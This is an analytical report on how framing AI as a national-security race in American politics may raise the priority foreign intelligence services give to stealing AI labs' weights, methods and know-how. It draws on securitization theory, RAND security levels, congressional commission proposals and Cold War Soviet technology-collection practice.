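# Securitization of AI and its effect on foreign intelligence targeting of AI labs

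## What securitization means and what spies want from AI labs

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. International relations scholars developed the concept in the last years of the Cold War and have since applied it to migration, climate change and cyberattacks. They now apply it to artificial intelligence because American officials, advisers and commentators increasingly describe AI as a matter of national survival. This framing could make AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) safer from foreign spies, or it could make them more attractive targets.

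Either answer is plausible at first glance. Alarm brings in funding and persuades companies and legislators to accept vetting, guards and secrecy that they would otherwise refuse. But foreign intelligence services read speeches too, and when a speaker calls a company's secrets decisive for the fate of nations, those services learn how valuable the secrets are thought to be.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

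Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They are usually called the Copenhagen School because they worked together at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. They started from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that changes the world instead of describing it, as "I do" makes a marriage. On this view, calling something a security threat is also a speech act. The speaker "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it", as Wæver wrote in 1995 (quoted in Baele and Thomson, *Securitization Theory*).

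Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the parts of a securitizing act. A speaker with some authority, perhaps a minister or a general, declares an existential threat to something with a legitimate claim to survive, called the referent object. This is usually the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or even a species. The speaker asks an audience, such as the public or fellow members of the elite, to accept extraordinary measures. For example, a senator might tell Congress (the audience) that the United States (the referent object) will fall under Chinese domination if China is first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks (the threat). The senator then argues that the government must therefore put the labs under military guard (the measure).

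Much AI policy does not require securitization. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that the Biden administration's 2023 order, which made developers of large models report on training and test results, resembles what governments already ask of drug makers and airlines. But they think a regime in which the state registered, monitored and controlled every system above some capability would probably require securitization first.

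The speech alone is only a securitizing move. It becomes a successful securitization when the relevant audience accepts it, and audiences often don't. In a case that was still unresolved when Max (2025) described it in *High vs. Low AGI*, American officials present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. The move's success depends on whether European firms, publics and policymakers, many with a commercial stake in the hardware, agree. Acceptance also comes in degrees. Vuori (2025) stresses in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* that a move can win acceptance without the resulting policy working. For example, Congress could grant every emergency power a speaker asked for, and the labs could still become easier to steal from.

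Scholars who use the theory study how people came to treat something as a threat, not whether the threat is real. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, yet only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights. Saying that someone has securitized Chinese espionage against AI labs therefore doesn't imply that the espionage is imaginary. The theory's founders preferred to avoid securitization because they thought emergency politics narrows debate and strengthens whoever holds power. But Rita Floyd's chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* defends the possibility that securitizing is sometimes a duty, and argues that whether the duty exists doesn't depend on what the people involved believe. If that is right, whether the threat is real matters at least to anyone deciding whether to securitize it.

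In their study of American AI texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme that divides security language into threat language and risk language. Threat language describes direct harm to something that must survive, typically at the hands of an enemy, and it justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm, and it justifies precaution, regulation and safety margins. Someone worried about the theft of AI models could use either. In threat language, they might say, "China is coming for our most powerful AI models, and unless we seal off the labs now, America will lose the contest that decides its survival." In risk language, they might say, "Theft of advanced AI models could spread dangerous capabilities, so developers should meet tested security standards and report breaches to a regulator."

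Both sentences could lead to the same security measures, but the first also tells a listener who the rival is, when the deadline is, and that the speaker thinks national survival depends on the models. The second also advertises the models somewhat, since "dangerous capabilities" will interest some people, but it reveals less about how much the speaker thinks they are worth.

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which all of humanity is presented as under threat. For example, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary bargaining.

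### The foreign listener

In classic securitization theory, the audience is the people whose acceptance the speaker needs. This leaves out foreign intelligence services, which also hear what the speaker says in public, a gap that matters for AI labs. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, call the audience one of the least developed concepts in the original formulation. Later writers gave it a more active role in accepting or refusing the speaker's claims, but this still doesn't account for listeners whose acceptance the speaker doesn't need.

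A foreign intelligence service that overhears the speech doesn't have to believe it, either. An analyst in Beijing may find it absurd that America could perish by losing an AI race, and still conclude that well-informed Americans rate these models very highly, or that the labs hold something better than they have released. The speech can therefore change the perceived value of a lab's secrets, meaning what a foreign government believes they are worth to it, rightly or wrongly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this sort of danger an "attention hazard". A 
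securitizing move can have this effect abroad even if it fails at home. If Congress ignores the warning and funds no protection, but a foreign service takes note, the labs get the worst outcome, because they attract attention without becoming more secure. A closed briefing that persuades one committee and reaches nobody else would be close to the best outcome.

Some theorists come close to this point. Vuori argues that securitizing moves change their context whether or not they succeed, but these changes are mostly to the rights and duties that bind speaker and audience, not to a foreign spy's list of targets. Vuori's earlier paper, *Deterring Things with Words* (2016), treats nuclear deterrence as a speech act. A deterrent threat is addressed to the adversary, so speech act theory can clearly accommodate a hostile listener. The AI case is more unusual because the speaker is addressing Congress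 and the adversary overhears.

*The Securitization Dilemma* (Van Rythoven, 2020) is the closest fit. In the older "security dilemma", one state arms for defence, its neighbours cannot tell defence from attack and arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe. Van Rythoven applies the same structure to speech. People must choose whether to describe something as a threat without knowing what the description will set off, and the result can be tragic. They are responsible for the effects whether or not they foresaw them. Espionage against AI labs fits this pattern well, because an official who keeps quiet may leave the labs unguarded, while one who speaks up may attract spies to them. This shows only that a warning can backfire. The size of the effect depends on what foreign intelligence services already knew and wanted.

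### What there is to steal, and how

The most obvious asset is the file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), called them a lab's "crown jewels" because they condense all the computing power, data and ingenuity that went into training. It cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce some 750 words of output. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. However, frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes it easier for defenders to notice a copy leaving the lab.

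Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply, lack the bulk of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers them. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and some of the best are short enough to explain over the phone. In one respect they are also worth more than weights, because a stolen method improves every model the thief trains from then on, not just one. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models far more usable. A rival that learned the technique before its inventors published it would have gained a lasting advantage, though not a model it could run that day. However, a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and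 engineers to apply it, and some methods become outdated within weeks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the knowledge in employees' heads among the insights to protect. Unlike a document, it can't be encrypted, and employees take it with them when they go home, attend conferences, and eventually change jobs.

Spies have three main ways to get at all this. The first is to break into the lab's systems, for example through unpatched software, a stolen password or a careless supplier. A real campaign chains several such steps together, and the equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The second is to use insiders, by bribing or blackmailing an employee or planting a job candidate. The third is to get a researcher talking. Intrusion is the natural route to weights, but the other two may work better for methods and know-how.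 The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human spying as their top concern. That ranking reflects the judgement of about twenty people, not a count of actual cases, but it makes sense because people can pass on methods and know-how in conversation.

The remaining method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies abilities without access to the weights and may require only customer accounts. Guards and security clearances do little to prevent it. A lab that sells access to its models can watch for suspicious patterns of use, but it has to keep providing outputs to customers to stay in business.

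### Capability and priority

A foreign intelligence service's capability is what it could do to a target if it chose. Its collection priority is the rank it gives that target, which determines the money and people it will commit and the risk it will accept. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* treats the two separately. It takes China's strong incentive to steal unreleased models as given and then considers the means, citing the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking activity rose 150 percent in 2024. Securitization mainly affects the incentive, since political speeches in Washington might change which targets Chinese hackers are assigned but don't make them more skilled.

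RAND's security levels, the most common measure in this field, combine capability and priority. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a defender needs to withstand it.

| Attack class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
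| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes up to OC4 seem to be ranked by skill, but the step from OC4 to OC5 is largely a matter of priority. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful that the most capable states put first. The same service can therefore confront a lab as either class, depending largely on how much priority it gives the lab. Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* describes the top level as "you are the priority target of a nation state cyber effort". A lab that had built its defences to SL4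 would be underprotected as soon as it became one of those top priorities, even if nothing at the lab had changed.

When RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each method of attack is, it told them to include the attacker's willingness to use that method if stealing the weights required it. The scores therefore already include some motivation, and they cannot show what would happen if motivation rose or fell. RAND also warns that a state which already owns the tools and networks pays far less for one more operation than the full cost of building them, so the gap between an ordinary target and a favoured one may be smaller than the budgets in the table suggest.

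RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by the top class of attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into concrete requirements for data centres, dates from May 2026. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the upper two security levels to involve isolated facilities shielded against electronic leakage, government-grade vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They doubt that companies could manage all of this without the state's help. So a lab that is a top-priority target would need a government's help to protect itself, and somebody would first have to persuade that government to act, which is the usual purpose of a securitizing move.

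## How American institutions made AI a matter of national survival

Congress helped make AI a matter of national survival by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. This temporary panel of executives, scientists and former officials was chaired by Eric Schmidt, who had run Google. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, the panel's executive director describes the mission Congress had set as maintaining America's advantage in AI, so the commissioners never had to argue that the advantage was worth keeping. In March 2021 they told Congress and the president that the country was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it within a decade. They also wanted Congress to double non-defence AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress funded chip factories through the CHIPS and Science Act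 of 2022, but research spending never came near that figure.

### Two languages in the official texts

Other parts of the government spoke about AI quite differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure the difference by labelling passages from 25 speech acts by American government bodies, technical organisations and the press (CNN and the New York Times). They used thirty codes, and applied "security" 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, far more often than "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "threat" (383) and "adversary" (255).

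"Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only seven times. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. Officials who wrote about enemies seldom wrote about rules in the same passage. This is decent evidence that the threat language and risk language described earlier are two separate ways of talking, not a distinction the researchers imposed.

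The language of a text depended a good deal on who wrote it. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounted for about 20 percent of the labels and "militarization" for under 2 percent. In the NSCAI text, "regulation" accounted for about 3 percent and "militarization" for about 11 percent, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. The text they cite is the commission's 2019 interim report, not the better-known report of 2021. They noticed that threat language came mostly from Trump's first term and risk language from Biden's, but they had too few documents to separate the effect of the president from that of the institution.

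The study has other weaknesses. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose the texts themselves, and they report no check on whether a second reader would have assigned the same labels. Long documents add more to the totals than short ones. A label can also reflect a document's subject rather than its attitude. For example, "militarization" made up nearly 44 percent of the labels in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, a subject that requires discussing the military. The texts also predate Trump's second term and provide little evidence of whether they persuaded anyone. The study supports the modest conclusion that before 2025 American institutions had not settled on one account of what AI threatened.

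### The call for a Manhattan Project

The boldest request came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security, and party leaders in Congress appoint its twelve members. It cannot make policy, but congressional staff draw ideas for bills from its annual report.

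The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program". The programme's purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners named two specific steps:

- Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money to match, so that it could pay AI, cloud and data centre companies to advance the goal of American leadership in AGI.
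- Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority grades that the government can attach to its orders.

A DX rating could have been the more drastic of the two. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, explained in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that it would not have let the government seize private property, but would have given it priority access to whatever the project needed, including Nvidia's chips, computing time in existing data centres, training data and industrial transformers. Ball thought this came close to command-and-control powers over part of the economy, combined with an open-ended commitment that might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

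It had every element of a securitizing move except a plainly stated threat, which Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, then provided. He told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

Two other commissioners explained the idea to Axios (2025) the following February. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it to the other members, said the project would rely on contracts with AI companies, just as the Apollo program and the original Manhattan Project had relied on contracts with industry. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken conceded that there were risks but preferred that the American government have the capability: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, worried more about complacency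 than about light regulation.

These answers make the proposal sound milder than its name, since they describe a set of government contracts with several competing companies. But the name spread more widely than these details, and a reader abroad who had seen only the headline would have imagined something much closer to the secret city at Los Alamos.

### How much evidence there was of a Chinese race

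Ball noticed that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear only in the recommendation, even though the roughly 800-page report has a detailed section on AI competition with China. Ball guessed that some of the commissioners had inserted the passage late, as a trial balloon. A difference in wording gives this some support. Ball and the trade publication MeriTalk quoted a version in which AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", while the commission's executive summary has "surpass". Neither version makes the goal fully clear, because the same sentence also counts systems that are only "as good as" people.

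The evidence elsewhere in the report concerned technological competition in general. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its finding that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to the next. That finding is consistent with a Chinese race to AGI but doesn't show one. China's 2017 national plan, which is usually cited as evidence of a race, did aim for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its targets were for industrial policy, such as a domestic AI industry worth a trillion yuan. The commission's report also made plain mistakes. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes don't refute the strategic argument, but they suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the report, even though its first recommendation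 was a crash programme to build AI.

The obvious precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. The warning helped justify a large build-up. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

Kuiken answered the demand for evidence by telling Axios that the commissioners should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument has some merit, because if being second would be catastrophic and the rival is secretive, proof may arrive too late to be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also just surprised many people by releasing R1, a model close to the American frontier. But the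 same argument would justify a crash programme whether China was racing in secret or not racing at all, and DeepSeek's success didn't show that the Chinese state was pursuing AGI.

Later testimony has mostly gone against Helberg's claim. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal was not to achieve AGI (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). A month earlier, Luong (2026), an analyst on the commission's own staff, had reached a similar view in *Two Loops*, a paper on China's open AI models. Luong wrote that China expects to win through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" and not through a single breakthrough model. The Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" means broadly capable AI, with an emphasis on uses such as raising factory output, and doesn't imply matching human intelligence. Luong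 leaves open whether China chose this strategy or fell back on it because American export controls had left it short of chips. If it was a fallback, China might change course once it had the chips. No outside analyst can rule out a secret programme either. Still, when the commissioners called for a race in 2024, they hadn't shown that China was also racing, and sixteen months later their own analyst described a competition over adoption instead.

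Ball also objected to comparing AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb is a weapon, whereas AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which modern armies depend on but nobody would think of developing through a single secret project. Ball asked who would lead the effort, whether the government would merge the labs, and whether it would let the public use the result. Ball doubted that America would win a race run by governments, because China could build power stations and concentrate its chips faster once it decided to.

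### From AGI to chips, quantum computers and Chinese models

A year later, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposed a crash programme for quantum computing instead of AI. The commissioners asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, because the first country to break current encryption might gain an irreversible advantage. They used Kuiken's reasoning again, this time in writing, and presumed for the purposes of the recommendation that China was "actively racing" and was probably hiding its best work. On AI, they asked for tighter control of chips, under which the government would require tracking technology in advanced chips and let Chinese customers rent access to the best of them through the cloud, but not buy them. Another recommendation, on competition in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so the public list may not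 show everything the commissioners wanted.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on what the commissioners call China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". The summary of its thirty recommendations in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in sensitive uses, and a requirement that chip exporters certify that sales to China don't take capacity America needs. It mentions no AGI project. In August even Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to an interview relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

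The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised a similar alarm in a report on Chinese AI models. It compared them to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning, and that Congress later spent billions to remove. The committee's requests include an American open-weight alternative, better tracking of which models are in use, and penalties for extracting capabilities from American models.

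Between 2024 and late 2026, the warning changed from China reaching AGI first to Americans already depending on Chinese models. A foreign intelligence service can learn less from the newer warning about what American labs keep secret, but it can still learn something, because the House report also attributes much of China's apparent progress to what Chinese companies extracted from American models.

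### The White House takes up the comparison

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, presented AI dominance as a national security imperative. Its more than ninety federal actions included lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and power supply, and exports of American AI. This fits poorly with the classic theory, whose founders worried that threat language would enlarge the state, because officials used the language of a race largely to reduce the state's role. The plan's closest equivalent to a DX rating was a proposal for agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency. A Senate subcommittee titled its September 2025 hearing on the plan "AI've Got a Plan" (Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026)). That isn't how legislators usually talk about national survival, though a pun proves very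 little.

In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use the combined platform to train AI models and agents for research. The commission had also invoked the Manhattan Project a year earlier, when its main request was a program to reach AGI. Trump's order set no such goal and left private labs in control of their own work. Because a president can't appropriate money by order, the mission depended on funding from Congress.

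On 29 September 2026, the day AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The order was close to a pure speech act, because it gave the government no new powers but applied the same official name to spreadsheet assistants and to machines that outthink humanity. The *Washington Examiner* reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

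The second step may matter more than the first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that securitization can happen through practice as well as speech, when officials start handling an issue as a threat. A president who wanted to treat AI as industrial policy could have put the commerce secretary in charge. Choosing the head of the intelligence community signals to officials, companies and foreign governments that AI is a matter for intelligence agencies and secrecy, whatever the task force goes on to do.

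Trump's tone on AI has changed over time, but he has consistently presented it as a rivalry with China. On 14 September, about two weeks before the naming order, he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave America far behind China, and later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". The "hoax" remark rejected the macrosecuritizing claim that AI puts all of humanity at risk. Trump still used the rivalry with China to set the limit on how much regulation would be acceptable.

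### Alarm and self-interest

One explanation is that the speakers meant what they said. Kuiken had worked in Congress for two decades, including as national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, and that kind of work involves thinking about what rivals might do. All twelve commissioners, appointed by both parties, approved the 2024 report. The concern also spanned administrations, as Biden had signed a national security memorandum on AI a month before the report. Congress created the commission to look for dangers in trade with China, so it would tend to find them even without lobbying.

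The other explanation is that companies profit from describing AI as a race. The contracts in the 2024 proposal would have gone to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and he suggested faster permitting for data centres as an example of what a public-private partnership could do. According to the same news report, carried by ThePrint, OpenAI had published its own blueprint for American AI strategy a week earlier and had also called for more government funding. That month OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap", a phrase that recalls the "missile gap", a Cold War claim that proved false. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the government for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material.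 By June 2026 a trade association of 80 companies, including frontier labs, was telling a Senate committee what it would take for America to win the "global AI race" (Flynn (2026)). The most influential independent voice, Leopold Aschenbrenner, also had a stake. His 2024 essay argued for an American lead as a matter of the free world's survival, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells caution that he also founded an AI investment firm.

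Both explanations can be true of the same person, and motives are hard to prove, but what people ask for is partial evidence. Someone alarmed about national survival should be willing to impose requirements on the labs, such as vetting, guards and limits on what researchers may publish. Someone who mainly wants to help the industry will ask for money, supplies and permits. The two steps specified in the 2024 recommendation were money and supplies. Neither would have required a lab to protect what it built, even though the commissioners had just said publicly that acquiring it was worth a Manhattan Project. That fits the second explanation better, although people who sincerely fear losing a race may also put speed before security. The industry also doesn't have a single interest. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips to China, so it doesn't want the race to lead to export controls.

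### What the speakers asked for and what they got

The campaign largely succeeded in changing how Congress talks about AI, and few people in Washington now need persuading that AI matters to national power. Axios found a "broad bipartisan appetite" for outcompeting China in early 2025. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, described support from both parties at a June 2026 hearing for keeping America's lead.

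The exceptional measures are much harder to find. Two years after the commission's request, Congress has not created a programme to build AGI. One reason may be that private investment made it look unnecessary. Luong cites an estimate that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers (another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion). But if legislators had believed that the nation's survival depended on who reached AGI first, they would probably not have left its development to private companies.

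Chip policy is the best test of whether the government treats AI as a matter of survival, because it has used its powers most there and doing so costs American companies real money. The results are mixed. In December 2025, weeks after the commission proposed that China should be able to rent advanced chips but not buy them, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The commission had anticipated the problem. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted a complaint, made in defence of the 2025 report's top recommendation, that national security priorities needed to be more than "a throw in in a trade negotiation". The government has since tightened the rules on renting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Two weeks later,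 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) still described American controls as at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, with a middle path the more likely outcome.

By the standards of securitization theory, AI has been partly securitized, with the change in language going further than the change in law. The speakers persuaded their audience that AI was a contest with China, but they mostly received what ordinary politics would have given them anyway: subsidies for chip factories, faster permits, some export controls and many hearings. A president can also still trade the issue away in a negotiation, so it hasn't fully left normal politics.

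## How public statements can raise an intelligence service's priorities

An alarmed speech in Washington makes a lab less safe only if people in a foreign government hear it, change their minds as a result, and then give their spies different work. They do nearly all of this in secret, so the best evidence comes from documents that leaked or that archives later released, most of them American or Soviet.

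### From a speech to an operation

Suppose a member of an American commission says that whichever country builds AGI first will dominate the century. A diplomat at a foreign embassy reads the remark and sends it home, where an analyst raises the estimate of what the labs' secrets are worth. In response, leaders or officials acting for them issue a requirement, which is a formal instruction to collect information on a subject. The intelligence service assigns people and money to it. An officer then approaches a researcher at a conference, or a hacker starts probing a lab's network.

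This process can fail at any step. Washington produces far more testimony and commentary than an embassy can report, so the remark may never reach anyone who influences priorities. The analyst may dismiss it as lobbying, or may already rate the labs so highly that it changes nothing. Leaders have to rank AI against other concerns, such as rival armies and exiled dissidents, and they can't raise its priority if it is already at the top. The service may accept the requirement but have nobody who can tell an important training method from a routine one, or the operation may fail.

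People can also skip links in this chain. A leader who sees the speech on the news doesn't need an analyst's estimate, and an ambitious officer may pursue a fashionable target before anyone asks. Evidence for one link doesn't establish the next. If a Chinese newspaper quotes an American senator on AGI, somebody in China was listening, but the quotation isn't evidence that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, hired anyone as a result.

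### How two governments ranked their targets

American agencies use the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which President Bush ordered in February 2003. NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an internal explanation for staff, described it as a matrix linking intelligence issues to particular places or organisations. One cell might pair missile development with North Korea. According to FAS's *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, the framework may be the most important administrative tool for running American intelligence, and its current rules date from January 2021.

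The rules for setting U.S. intelligence priorities are in a short ODNI directive, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads submit requests, and a senior expert on each topic weighs them and recommends a ranking. Only the director of national intelligence can change a priority, either on orders from the White House, after a routine review, or when a new issue emerges. Agencies then label their collection requirements with the framework's codes, and the rankings inform their budgets. ExecutiveGov reported that President Biden later told senior officials to update a separate list, the President's Intelligence Priorities, at least every two years.

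A foreign politician's speech could affect this system by alarming someone in the White House or by giving a topic expert a reason to propose an ad hoc change. But under the directive, officials must weigh the value of spying on a target against the risk of exposure, so a target can become more valuable and still not be worth the risk.

The Soviet system for stealing technology started with engineers. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T, the KGB's science and technology branch, who passed its documents to French intelligence in the early 1980s under the code name Farewell. The KGB set up the directorate in 1970, with an operating arm called Line X, to investigate Western research and development (Oleson, 2024). The fullest public description of the wider system is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily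 Significant Western Technology* (1985).

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, was at the centre of this system and brought together the heads of the main defence ministries. When designers hit a problem, they asked for a Western document or machine that might solve it. The VPK compiled these requests into lists and gave each item a priority, a maximum price and an organisation to obtain it. In the mid-1970s, for example, the radio ministry wanted technical documents on three models of IBM computer. The VPK gave the job to the KGB and named IBM as the source. Other items went to the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), the trade ministry or the East European services. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for this work, a sum the Pentagon valued at roughly $1.4 billion.

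In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year. Collectors met about a third of them, and the rest stayed on the list. Each year the VPK told the party's Central Committee how many requirements collectors had met and how much money this had saved, so success in stealing a technology could justify asking for more of it.

In this system, an American speech would have affected collection only if it prompted someone entitled to make requests, such as a minister or chief designer, to make one. The lists did not simply follow American spending either. Du Pont ranked 80th among Pentagon contractors by contract value in 1983, but tenth by how often the Soviets named it as a source of technology they needed. The Pentagon published the paper while arguing for tighter export controls, so it had a strong reason to make the threat look large. The paper's account of the procedure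 is probably more reliable than its totals.

Almost nothing comparable is public about China. The Chinese government has not published a counterpart to the American directive, and no defector's published papers show its collection lists the way Vetrov's showed the VPK's. Industrial plans show which technologies Chinese leaders want, and criminal cases show some of what spies went after, but neither shows who ranked the targets or why a ranking changed. Communist rule in both countries is not enough reason to assume that Beijing copied the Soviet system. Any claim that an American speech moved AI up a Chinese list is therefore an inference.

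### Five effects of a statement

The simplest effect of a public statement is to draw attention. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an attention hazard as the risk created by "the mere drawing of attention" to potent ideas or data, even when they are already known. An adversary has a huge number of possible ways of doing harm to search through, and public debate about the most dangerous ones shortens that search. Bostrom's example is a country that constantly talks about defending itself against viruses, which suggests to its enemies that viruses are a promising weapon.

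The standard real-world example comes from Ayman al-Zawahiri, the Egyptian militant who later led al-Qaeda. In 1999 he wrote to an associate that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy such weapons were to make. This evidence is unusually direct because Zawahiri was describing the effect of the warnings on his own side. It suggests that public warnings can lead a group to consider a weapon it had overlooked.

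But this is one man's explanation in one message, and it can't show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have missed the idea. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway four years earlier, and anyone looking for unconventional weapons could have got the idea from the news coverage. Al-Qaeda's interest also never led to a biological attack. Above all, large states have technical directorates that scan the world's research, and al-Qaeda in 1999 had none. China's intelligence services already know about OpenAI. For them, public attention probably matters more for less obvious targets, as when a hearing identifies an obscure supplier that every lab depends on.

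A statement can also raise the perceived value of a target the service already knows. The Soviet VPK set different price limits for different targets, approving over 50,000 rubles for documents on the American space shuttle's control system and over 200,000 for selected research papers on antimissile defence. Calling a lab's work decisive for national survival could lead a service to value it more highly. Staying silent isn't always safer, because an adversary who notices clumsy concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable, as Bostrom points out. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but a foreign service that believed an exaggerated claim about AGI would behave much as if the claim were true.

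Statements that imply a deadline can make theft more urgent. Many Soviet thefts were useful mainly because they saved time. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development. Saving time is worth more to a government that thinks the contest will end soon. A speaker who says that AGI will arrive within two years therefore gives a foreign service a reason to act now, and perhaps to use quick, noisy methods such as mass phishing rather than spend a decade placing a recruit.

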